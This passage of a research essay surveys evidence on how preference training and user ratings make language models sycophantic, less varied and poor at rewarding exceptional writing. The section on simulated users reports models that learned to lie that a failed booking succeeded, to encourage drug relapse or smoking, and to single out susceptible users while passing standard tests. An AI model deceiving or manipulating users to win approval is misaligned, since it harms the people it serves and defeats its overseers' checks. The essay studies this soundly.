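Two years earlier, Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic had looked for such a preference in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowd workers chose the more helpful of two answers. They had GPT-4 describe how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether the answer matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model using these features correctly predicted the workers' choices for 71.3% of new pairs.

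Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors that an answer would win, but no single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthful answers were also more likely to win, so the raters' preference for agreement is a problem only when agreement and truth conflict.

To create that conflict, the team wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 common misconceptions. One answer corrected the user and explained why. Another agreed with the user, and the researchers made it as persuasive as possible by using a reward model to pick it from 4,096 attempts. People usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise. The reward model used to train Claude 2 showed a similar pattern, and on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeable answer higher 45% of the time. When the correction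 came without an explanation, it scored the agreeable answer higher 95% of the time. The human judges didn't hold the false beliefs and couldn't look anything up, so users rating their own conversations could do better or worse.

A much larger study from Meta, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), separates deserved from undeserved agreement with the user. It used a model to grade answers in three collections of human preferences on a seven-step scale, from a strong challenge to explicit validation. The table gives the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

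| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judged | Crowd workers imagining themselves as the user | Users of a public site for comparing chatbots | Annotators in five countries |
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

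The preference for agreement is weak. Many comparisons were ties, and where the two answers differed, the more agreeable one won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment. Much of the preference was for agreeing with claims that were true. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that it is too broad to say human feedback teaches models to flatter because people like flattery. Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred answers that resisted invalid moral claims, which suggests that asking "which is better?" does not always reward agreement.

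The Chatbot Arena column is the most relevant to thumbs ratings, though, because its voters are ordinary users. Their preference for agreement was largest when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, and it rose from 7.8 points when little was at stake to 16.3 when the stakes were high. The three collections differ in their prompts and models as well as their judges, so the difference in their results may not be because the Chatbot Arena judges were the users themselves.

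### The *Science* experiments on personal advice

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) examines requests for advice, the kind of conversation in which Chatbot Arena's users seemed to favor agreement most. It first compares answers from 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, with people's answers to the same requests. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

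The 49% figure appears to mean percentage points. On 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48 points higher. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, choosing only posts where the community had ruled against the writer. The models sided with the writer in 51% of them. Stanford University (2026), where most of the team works, describes the 49% as the average for these two sets. On a third set, of 6,560 statements about harmful acts such as lying or forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

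The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute in which outsiders had sided against them, and read one reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the other, 800 participants spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a model. Again, half got a model that took their side and the rest got one that did not.

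In all three experiments, people rated the sycophantic answers 9% to 15% better. They also trusted the sycophantic model 6% to 9% more in two of the experiments, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. Yet the advice appears to have served them badly. After the live chats, participants with the sycophantic model were 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, half of those who had received sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the others. Fortune (2026) reports that participants rated the two kinds of answer about equally objective, so many may not have noticed that the model was siding with them.

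These experiments closely resemble thumbs ratings, because each person saw only one kind of answer and judged it immediately. However, every model either endorsed or criticised the participant, with no balanced version, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. A correction that also acknowledged the person's feelings might have earned higher ratings than plain criticism did. The live chats were also about private conflicts that nobody else had assessed, so some participants may have been right.

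Actual user ratings show the same pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined user-rated conversations with Claude that a classifier had flagged as potentially disempowering, meaning that the user risked losing some independence of judgement or action. These conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up than average in every subject area. The researchers note that they can't tell how the same users would have rated a different answer. People who confide in a chatbot may be more grateful than people who ask it to fix a spreadsheet.

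### How a slight preference grows in training

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains mathematically how training can turn a seemingly small preference, such as a 59% win rate, into a strong habit.

Their account starts with the raters. Suppose a user states a false belief, and raters choose an answer that agrees over one that corrects him 60% of the time. A reward model that fits the Bradley-Terry formula has to reproduce that rate, so it must score agreement higher by

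$$\Delta = \log\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41.$$

Training then multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty. Let $p$ be the share of the starting model's answers that agree with the false belief. If all agreeing answers have one score and all corrections another, the share after training is

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{\Delta/\beta}}{p\,e^{\Delta/\beta} + (1-p)}.$$

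With $p = 30\%$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the model agrees 54% of the time after training. With $\beta = 0.1$, it agrees 96% of the time. Only the strength of the training differs between the two cases, not the raters' opinion.

Real answers don't fall into two groups with fixed scores, so Shapira and colleagues prove a more general version:

$$p' - p = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}.$$

Here $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ among the starting model's agreeing answers, $m_0$ is the average among its corrections, and $Z$ is the average among all its answers. Agreement grows exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. Because the exponential gives high scores more weight, a few agreeing answers with exceptional scores can make agreement grow under strong training, even if corrections score higher on average. The factor $p(1-p)$ keeps the change very small for a model that is already sure of the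 facts and almost never agrees with the false belief.

The strength of raters' preferences matters too. Suppose raters slightly favour agreement in nine pairs out of ten, by 55% to 45%, but reject it by 95% to 5% in the tenth. The average log-odds for agreement is about −0.11, so the reward model scores corrections higher on average, even though raters preferred agreement in most pairs. Strong disapproval of the worst flattery can therefore outweigh a mild, widespread liking for it.

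To find out which case is more common, the researchers used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On 30% to 40% of the questions, the answers that agreed scored higher on average. As N grew, choosing the highest-scoring of N answers made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

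Training on preferences can also reduce sycophancy, as it did for most questions in this test. Sharma and colleagues had found similarly mixed results. When they used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often, but Claude 2 repeated them more often over the course of its reinforcement learning. They also found that the model was sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so some of the sycophancy came from pretraining or imitation.

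Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias toward agreement is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, as is always the case with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A rater who shares the user's misconception will tend to prefer the answer that repeats it, and the user is the person most likely to share it. The researchers have not tested this idea, but it would fit the high Chatbot Arena figures for invalid moral claims.

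They also propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 0.41, the size of the raters' bias, is exactly enough to prevent any increase in agreement. To apply the penalty, developers would need a program that reliably recognises both false beliefs and agreement with them. A policy might learn to exploit that program's mistakes too, for instance by phrasing its agreement as a neutral summary.

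Replacing the raters with a model and a rubric doesn't automatically remove the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write rubrics for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, chosen as likely to encourage sycophancy. Their request didn't mention agreement, but the supportiveness rubric penalised answers that challenge the user's position, and the social harmony rubric rewarded avoiding contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on each rubric, and another on a rubric that favoured the opposite value. In all 20 pairs, the model trained on the original rubric agreed inappropriately more often than its counterpart. The average rates were 39.9% and 36.9%. The difference is small and comes from values chosen to produce it. With 20 values picked at random, the effect went in both directions. But a company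 that writes "be supportive" into its standards should check which answers its judge model rewards as a result.

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, investigated how far a model might go to earn thumbs-up. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on ratings from simulated users, played by other language models told whom to imitate. In each round, the Llama model talked to these users, and the researchers trained it with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization on the conversations with especially high or low ratings.

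In one setting, a user asked the chatbot to book a ticket, and the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave the chatbot poor ratings when it honestly reported the error. It learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip by raising doubts about the weather in New York. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use, and rated it well if it encouraged them. A model that had given sensible advice began encouraging them within a few rounds of training.

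The researchers then had only some of the therapy users reward such encouragement. Even when 2% of users did so, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their plans, while giving everyone else normal advice. That change would barely affect an average quality score. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples during training did little to reduce the behaviour, and using another model to filter out bad conversations sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

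Williams and colleagues designed these settings to produce the problem, and they acknowledge that the simulated feedback isn't representative of users in general. The susceptible users were also easy to recognise, because the background information in the prompt hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The experiment therefore can't show how often training on real users' ratings leads to manipulation. But a model's response depends on the whole conversation, so it can learn to treat susceptible users differently from the rest, and the majority's ratings then have little influence on how it treats the minority. This weakens the common defence that the sensible majority will outvote the few who reward bad advice.

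### Where approval does follow quality

Much of this evidence concerns moral questions, personal disputes and flattery, but people use chatbots for many other things. Users can see the failure when they ask for a hundred words and get three hundred, when their code crashes, or when a recipe leaves out the oven temperature. In such cases they have no reason to prefer the worse answer. Many of the complaints that Don-Yehiya and colleagues studied were about failures like these, and OpenAI described thumbs ratings as often useful even in its account of the GPT-4o update.

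In each of these cases, the user can observe the failure before rating the answer and has nothing to gain by overlooking it. Approval becomes less reliable when either condition fails. The simulated traveller wanted an honest booking but couldn't see the error, just as a programmer may not see the security hole in code that runs. A participant in the *Science* experiments could read all the advice, but it was pleasant to hear that the other person was to blame.

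A company could therefore trust ratings for some requests but not others. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend something similar for preference data in general. Developers would sort the examples by the kind of claim the user makes and whether it is valid, check each group for a bias toward agreement, and give less weight to groups where the bias is strong. This would keep what users can tell developers about failed instructions and broken code. But a person or a model must first decide which users are wrong, and that is hardest for contested and personal claims, where the sorting matters most.

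### Do later ratings work better?

If users approve of bad advice because they haven't seen its results, a company could ask them later. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI similarly blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

*RLHS* (2025) develops the idea into a training method called hindsight simulation. Suppose a shopper asks a chatbot whether a vacuum cleaner works on thick carpet. If she rates the answer immediately, she is rating how well she expects the vacuum cleaner to work, so the chatbot can improve its rating by raising her hopes. In hindsight simulation, a real or simulated user acts on the advice, a model simulates the outcome, and the user rates the answer only after seeing that outcome. A confident but false claim that the vacuum cleaner works on thick carpet then earns a bad rating,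 because the shopper has seen it fail in the simulation. The method depends on how well the model predicts outcomes. Accurate prediction may be feasible for a product with known specifications, but it is harder for a quarrel between sisters.

The company could avoid the simulation by waiting for real outcomes. The woman who asked for a wedding toast, for example, could report after the wedding whether the guests laughed. But few users would bother, and the laughter would depend on her delivery and how much the guests had drunk as well as on the text. The company would also have to wait days for a signal that it now gets in seconds.

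A short delay before rating can even make the problem worse. In another of Williams and colleagues' settings, users asked whether they should try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking, and rated the chatbot's later messages after they had decided. In the simulation, those who went ahead had a pleasant first experience and were in a better mood when they rated, so the chatbot learned to leave out the risks to get more users to go ahead. Ratings collected after twenty years of smoking, rather than after the first cigarette, would not reward that advice.

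Measuring whether people come back doesn't help either. Cheng and colleagues' participants said they were more likely to return to the model that had taken their side, although they were asked right after the conversation and the study didn't track whether they returned. If the effect holds over months, rewarding retention will encourage sycophancy just as rewarding thumbs-up ratings does. A later measure can correct the bias only if it records something that flattery harms, such as whether the user made up with her friend, and companies have good reasons not to monitor that.

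### Sycophancy in recent models

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested 14 models with 3,298 messages written to invite sycophantic agreement. The newest were Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the results describe models from early 2026, not the latest releases. A grading model checked whether each answer failed to challenge a claim it should have challenged, and matched human judgements about 92% of the time.

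Rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across the models, with some of the Claude models close to zero. Developers can evidently make a model that rarely gives in to this kind of pressure, although the test doesn't show which rewards they used to do it. Models with low rates may contradict users who are right. The test wouldn't detect this because its messages contain only claims that are false, disputed or impossible to verify, so a model that contradicted everyone would do very well.

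When a user's message suggested they didn't want to hear disagreement, the models agreed inappropriately 34.2% of the time on average, compared with 14.0% when the user seemed open to it.

Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question also raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The models' training was the same in both conditions, so having more information about the user can by itself make a chatbot more sycophantic. This is another reason for caution in interpreting the GPT-4o update, which changed the use of memory and the reward at the same time. However, the profiles were synthetic and came directly before the question. Their effect was smaller when a long conversation came in between.

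## Can training on preferences reach exceptional work?

Even if a company could remove all sycophancy from its ratings, so that users rewarded only answers they had good reason to like, training on those ratings might still not make a good model exceptional. The reward would have to distinguish outstanding answers from competent ones and give enough credit to answers that only a minority of users love. The model would also have to produce some outstanding answers during training, and keep its answers varied enough to continue finding them.

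### Can reward models recognise better writing?

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested recognition with WritingPreferenceBench, which has 1,800 pairs of texts, two thirds in English and the rest in Chinese, in genres from product manuals to poetry. The researchers wanted the texts in each pair to differ in creativity, style and emotional effect, but not in anything easier to check.

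Twenty language models each wrote five answers to every writing task. An automatic filter discarded about 15% of the answers for bad grammar, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the task. Trained annotators then scored answers from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant original and fit to publish. A pair of answers entered the test only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same answer, the scores differed by at least one point and the lengths were not too far apart. In English, the median scores were 3 for the preferred answers and 2 for the others, so the typical pair compared publishable work with competent but predictable work.

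Four conventional reward models, which output a score without giving reasons, picked the preferred text 52.7% of the time on average, barely better than chance. Ying and colleagues contrast this with the 95% that reward models achieve on RewardBench, a standard test that depends heavily on spotting unsafe content, factual errors and ignored instructions. They attribute the 42-point drop to the lack of such objective differences between the texts in their own test.

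The size of that fall is uncertain because the two tests use different texts. One of the four reward models is specialized for mathematics, and another was right on 62.6% of the English pairs, well above chance. The English results for two of the models are identical in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error. The researchers also did not fully remove length differences, since the preferred English texts varied about three times as much in length as the rejected ones. The safer conclusion is that some widely used reward models are poor at telling publishable writing from competent writing.

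Reward models that reason before they score did better, mostly because of one model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B. It chose correctly on 81.8% of the English pairs and 73.3% of the Chinese ones, while the other two models of this kind scored between 50% and 63%. Reasoning alone doesn't explain the success, since general-purpose language models that reason at length had no consistent advantage as judges over those that don't. The fourteen general-purpose models averaged 53.9%. In English, OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1%, compared with 68.7% for Doubao-1.5-Pro, which does no extended reasoning.

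Training on the right examples can help. Xia and colleagues used language models to sort their story test by the quality that most distinguished the preferred story from its three rivals. Where that quality was creativity, training on story preferences raised the rate at which an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model picked the preferred story from 53.1% to 78.8%. Its gain on fluency was about half as large, from 60.4% to 74.2%. Creativity therefore seems learnable, at least as the sorting models classified it.

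Optimists add that judging is easier than producing, so a model can learn from a judge no more talented than itself. Motwani and colleagues' experiments support this, since their models picked stories that were better than the models' typical attempts. But that advantage is an average over sets of drafts, and a judge can achieve it by rejecting weak drafts, even if it can't tell which of the two best is brilliant.

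### Do ordinary readers recognise better writing?

A reward model can't learn the difference between good and exceptional from people who don't notice it. In a study of author imitation, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared 28 readers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing with 516 college-educated general readers. Both groups read pairs of passages of up to 450 words, one by a human writer and one by a model, and chose which they thought was better written without knowing who wrote it.

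The study reports odds ratios, which are easy to misread. If readers choose the machine's passage with probability $p$, the odds ratio in this design is

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2.$$

An odds ratio of 0.13 therefore means choosing the machine's passage about 27% of the time, not 12%. The table shows the writing quality results as percentages, along with each group's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance.

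| | Readers trained in creative writing | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the machine's passage, prompted models | 27% | 57% |
| Chose the machine's passage, fine-tuned model | 58% | 70% |
| Agreement within the group, prompted models | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Agreement within the group, fine-tuned model | 0.67 | 0.12 |

Experts and general readers had opposite preferences when the models were only prompted with instructions and samples of an author's work. A company that trained its model on the general readers' choices would have moved it toward prose that the experts disliked. Surveying more general readers would not have helped, because a larger sample would only have made the 57% estimate more precise.

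General readers also agreed very little with one another. With evenly matched passages, a kappa of 0.08 means that two readers make the same choice about 54% of the time, versus 70% for a kappa of 0.41. Low agreement doesn't necessarily mean that they choose at random. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) grouped readers by the features of the stories they liked, and found a group, mostly lay readers, who valued accessible text and rich language. That taste is coherent, but it would miss some kinds of exceptional writing.

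The experts may also have been biased. The same 28 people wrote the human passages, and although nobody judged her own, they may have favoured the style their programmes teach. The groups did agree about the fine-tuned model, so experts and the public can approve of the same writing. A company would have to collect some expert judgements alongside its users' ratings to find out where the two agree.

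### An answer that a minority loves

Even readers with excellent taste differ, and a reward that counts approvals favours the answer that the fewest people dislike. Suppose a hundred people read two short stories. Story A is pleasant and gets a thumbs-up from 80 of them. Story B delights 30 but doesn't interest the other 70. The binary reward is 0.80 for A and 0.30 for B. With a KL weight of $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the probability of A relative to B by $e^{5} \approx 150$. The 30 delighted readers and the 80 mildly satisfied ones pressed the same button, so the data don't distinguish delight from mild satisfaction.

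A scale from 1 to 10 would record how much each reader likes a story. Suppose 80 of 100 readers give story A a 6 and the other 20 give it a 4, for an average of 5.6. Story B gets a 10 from the 30 readers who love it. If the other 70 give it a 4, it averages 5.8 and beats A, but if they give it a 3, it averages 5.1 and loses. The average still depends on how much the story bores people who were never going to love it. A company that wants exceptional work could instead reward the share of readers who give a 9 or 10, which is 30% for B and zero for A, but it would have to accept more stories that most people dislike.

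Comparisons have the same weakness. If the 30 admirers choose B and the other 70 choose A, a standard reward model scores A higher, however strongly the admirers feel. Strong optimisation then exaggerates the majority's preference. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) cites evidence that training on a single reward can make the majority's choice almost completely dominant.

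Personal reward models avoid this by predicting what a particular user will like. In a simple version, the model learns a few features that matter to many people, such as humour, plainness or surprise, and gives each user her own weights:

$$r(x,y,u) = \sum_k w_{u,k}\, f_k(x,y).$$

Here $f_k$ measures how strongly the answer shows feature $k$, and $w_{u,k}$ is how much user $u$ values it. If the company could identify B's 30 admirers with such a model, it could give them B and everyone else A. At least 50 of the remaining 70 readers like A, so between 80 and 100 people would be satisfied and 30 of them delighted, which no single story achieves.

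The weights are hard to learn. At Meta's rate of one heart per thousand messages, someone who receives 20 answers a day leaves a heart about once every 50 days, so a personal model would have to rely mostly on what she writes back or on people who seem similar. Jin and colleagues' persona-based method relied on users' replies and scored less than a point higher on AlpacaEval than the same training with a reward model that ignored the user. That benchmark tests general instruction-following, so it may understate the benefit to individuals. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that personal information can also make a model more sycophantic.

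Personal reward models avoid averaging people's tastes together, but they still predict each person's taste from past reactions. If a reader has never read a story like B, her past reactions give little evidence that she would love it. Her approval would also show only that the story suits her, whereas an exceptional story has to impress knowledgeable judges.

### How can training reward an answer that seldom appears?

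If one in every hundred of a model's answers to a prompt is exceptional, the chance that four samples contain at least one is

$$1 - 0.99^4 \approx 3.9\%.$$

In a run over 10,000 prompts with four answers each, only about 390 prompts would get even one exceptional answer. For the rest, training can only favor some ordinary answers over others. A better reward model can't supply the missing exceptional answers, because it only scores what the policy produces.

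Supporters of reinforcement learning reply that small gains add up. Suppose the developer trains the model on the highest-scoring of four answers, the new model writes exceptional answers as often as they appeared among the winners, and the process repeats. How fast this works depends on how often the reward model prefers an exceptional answer to an ordinary one. This simplified calculation uses the average accuracy of the conventional models on WritingPreferenceBench, the best reasoning model's accuracy and a perfect judge:

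| Judge's accuracy on pairs | Share of exceptional answers at the start | After one round | After four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52.7% | 1% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| 81.8% | 1% | 2.4% | 27% |
| 100% | 1% | 3.9% | 92% |

With a good judge, exceptional answers stop being rare within a few rounds, so rarity alone need not stop progress, as optimists argue. With a judge close to guessing, training mostly reproduces the existing mixture of answers. The calculation assumes that the judge's mistakes are random and that its accuracy never changes. In practice, judges make systematic mistakes, and training over-optimises for them. The calculation also assumes that the model can already write an exceptional answer now and then. If only one answer in a million were exceptional, training might never get a useful sample.

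Long training runs have improved models, including Motwani and colleagues' fiction model and most versions of Meta's characters. In both cases the average improved steadily, which could happen if a model became more consistently good without writing anything outstanding.

Repeated selection can make unusual answers disappear. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) simulated this with simple probability distributions, using a filter that kept samples close to its own reference data. In one simulation, a small cluster stood for a rare kind of answer. When each generation's filtered samples replaced the old data, the cluster vanished with 100 or 300 samples and almost vanished with 500. In another simulation, the spread of the samples shrank from about 2.0 to 0.24 even though the researchers kept all the earlier data. Language models are far more complicated, but the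 mechanism is relevant to any judge that mistrusts unfamiliar answers, and exceptional answers are often unfamiliar.

### Why preference training reduces variety

The one-in-a-hundred example depends on the model continuing to offer different answers. Training usually makes its answers more alike. Researchers call this mode collapse because the answers concentrate on a few common types, or modes. In an early demonstration, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2023) found that models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback handled unfamiliar kinds of prompts better than models trained by imitation, but produced less varied output.

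Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of the loss to the raters. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, which the researchers call typicality bias. As a measure of how typical an answer is, they use the probability that a model with only pretraining gives it, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. Leaving out a noise term, they describe the learned reward as

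$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x),$$

where $q$ is the answer's real usefulness and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the standard solution for reward with a KL penalty gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma}\, e^{\,q(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

If $\alpha$ is positive, $\gamma$ is greater than 1, and training amplifies the model's existing tendencies. For example, with $\alpha = \beta = 0.1$, $\gamma$ is 2. If one of two equally good story openings starts out four times as likely as the other, it ends up 16 times as likely. An unusual answer that starts out 100 times less likely than an equally good stock answer ends up 10,000 times less likely. To become as likely as the stock answer after training, it would need to be about 0.92 points higher in real usefulness, twice the lead it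 would need without the bias.

To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public set of human ratings, in which both answers had the same score for correctness. Raters gave higher marks for overall helpfulness to the answer to which a pretrained model assigned a higher probability. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 ± 0.07 using one model to measure typicality and 0.65 ± 0.07 using another. These estimates use average log-probabilities per token, so one can't put them directly into the formula, but the bias was clearly positive.

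Equally correct answers can still differ in quality. A conventional explanation may be easier to follow, and a rater who prefers it for that reason isn't making a mistake. Some of what the researchers measured as bias may therefore be legitimate preference. Either way, the model's answers become less varied, because when many answers are about equally good, even a slight preference for the familiar one determines which answer the model gives.

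In the paper's examples, a model asked three times for a story beginning "Without a goodbye" wrote each time about a woman called Elara who vanishes and leaves her side of the bed cold. Each opening is competent, and a user who saw only one might well give it a thumbs-up, but no one could tell from that rating that the next user also got a story about Elara.

### Is preference training the main cause?

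Zhang and colleagues also measured the variety of poems from Tülu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model whose developers released a version from every stage of training. The variety score is 0% when all the poems mean the same and rises as their meanings differ. It fell from 45.4% for the pretrained model to 20.8% after imitation of example answers, and then to 10.8% after direct preference optimisation. Imitation and preference training each cut the score roughly in half.

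Karouzos and colleagues examined the training stages more closely in Olmo 3, a family of open 7-billion-parameter models. They drew 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much of the pretrained model's variety in meaning remained. The Think version learned to reason by imitating two other models. The Instruct version then learned from a broader mixture of sources.

| Change, as a share of the pretrained model's variety | Think | Instruct |
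|---|---|---|
| Imitation | −62% | −38% |
| Direct preference optimisation | −4% | −23% |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | +4% | −5% |
| Variety remaining | 38% | 34% |

Preference training removed little from Think because imitating just two models had already removed so much, but it had more to remove from Instruct. The data therefore matter at least as much as the method. A GPT model judged some of the preference pairs for Instruct, so human raters can't be the only source of the problem. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes a similar case, in which researchers traced one open model's stock tales of a man called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its later training data.

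In creative writing, the 16 answers from the pretrained Olmo model amounted to about 6.9 distinct stories, and those from the finished models to about 2.6. Yet a judge model chose the finished models' stories over the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time. Versions trained only on other rewards, without imitation or preferences, kept nearly all the variety but won only about half the time. A pretrained model often ignores instructions, so it is easy to beat. Still, most users would rather have a story from the finished models, even though those stories are less varied. Training improved the typical story but reduced the variety from which an exceptional one might come.

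Some variety is lost because training removes mistakes. On a set of basic programming problems, Karouzos and colleagues attributed 38% of the loss to correct answers becoming more alike and the rest to wrong answers disappearing. On instructions with checkable requirements, correct answers becoming more alike accounted for 83% of the loss. Collapse also isn't inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models were too varied for their task, and that imitation training could bring variety closer to the target from either direction.

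### Getting the variety back

The easiest remedy, verbalized sampling, needs no training. Zhang and colleagues ask a model for five answers instead of one, with an estimate of each answer's probability. They argue that asking for one joke produces the most typical joke, whereas asking for a distribution produces something closer to the range the model learned in pretraining. A user can also ask for answers with a probability below 10%, which pushes the model toward less obvious ideas.

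Across creative tasks, verbalized sampling made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking directly. After preference training, Tülu 3 kept about two thirds of its original variety with verbalized sampling and less than a quarter without it. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), people rated pairs of poems 2.39 with verbalized sampling and 1.90 with direct requests. For jokes, the rating rose from 1.83 to 3.01, but just asking for five jokes gave 2.93.

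That last result suggests that much of the benefit comes from asking for several answers at once. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reached a similar conclusion after measuring what share of the valid answers to simple questions each method found. After 100 attempts, a small Llama model had found 93.8% with verbalized sampling and 92.4% with an ordinary request for many answers. GPT-4o found more with the ordinary request (92.8%) than with verbalized sampling (87.2%).

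In Zhang and colleagues' study, people rated how different the answers were, while a model judged their quality and found it comparable. Five varied toasts are more likely than five similar ones to include an exceptional one, but someone still has to pick it out. A user with time to read all five may do this better than a reward model. She could also choose the one that suits her, and her choice would provide a comparison between drafts, which a thumbs-up on a single draft does not.

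Other methods reward variety during training. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes three. DivPO favours good but rare answers when it selects training pairs, a second method gives unique answers more weight in the training objective, and CRPO rewards novelty and surprise alongside usefulness. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) proposes using special tokens to set which of several modes the model writes in, so that it can learn distinct styles instead of settling on one.

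Variety in a model's answers helps reinforcement learning as well as giving users a choice. *PRISM* (2026) points out that when all of a model's attempts follow the same path, the reward compares only near-copies and improvement stalls. Its method keeps several kinds of correct solution available during training in mathematics and programming. Zhang and colleagues found a related benefit when they had models write 1,000 competition mathematics problems and then trained smaller models on them. Training on problems from direct requests lowered average accuracy from 32.8% to 30.6%, while training on problems from a multi-turn form of verbalized sampling raised it to 37.5%.

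In mathematics, a program can discard novel answers that are wrong, but an essay can be novel just by being strange, so rewarding novelty encourages strangeness. A method such as DivPO relies on a quality score to prevent this, so it still faces the problem of recognizing exceptional answers. Rewarding variety can stop training from erasing these answers, but making them more common requires a judge who can tell them from merely odd ones. Li and colleagues at Meta tie their reward to expert texts for this reason.

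### What blind tests by experts show

The fine-tuned models in the Chakrabarty study are the strongest evidence that machine prose can satisfy expert readers. The researchers bought the complete works of 30 living authors and cut them into excerpts of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o described the content of each excerpt, and the team trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to reproduce the excerpts from their descriptions. Training and generation cost a median of $81 per author.

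Across both groups of readers, the machine's passages won more than half of the quality comparisons for 28 of the 30 authors, and the advantage was statistically clear for 21. A machine-text detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. According to *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), writers who learned they had preferred machine-written text often lost confidence in their own taste, and many said they could no longer reliably tell good machine writing from human writing.

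These results concern short passages in existing authors' styles, and the human competitors were talented graduate students imitating the same authors. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that the task still demands original composition. But beating a gifted imitator 58% of the time is a lower standard than producing writing that experts would place among the best they have read.

GPT-4o had already gone through preference training, but the experts' verdict reversed only after the model was trained by imitation, which used no ratings or comparisons.

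The prompted models in that test were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Newer models have long since replaced them, and how the models of late 2026 would do with the same readers is unknown. In Li and colleagues' tests, the best commercial models came close to the human originals on scientific papers and fell well short on stories. But a model scored the writing, so the results are weak evidence of what a panel of novelists would think.

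Even if a panel of judges preferred a commercial model's writing, that wouldn't show that preference training was the cause. Commercial models also learn from books, example answers, other kinds of reward and often other models' output. OpenAI has described the types of signal it combines, but not how much weight it gives each one. To show that preference training produces exceptional writing, a developer would have to train the same model with and without it and have experts judge the results blind.

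## Training models to avoid controversial positions

Companies also train chatbots to be reticent, meaning that they don't give their own opinions in disputes over politics and values. This poses the same problem as training them to give brilliant answers. No program can check whether an answer about abortion is fair or whether a wedding toast is moving, so the developer has to base the reward on somebody's judgement.

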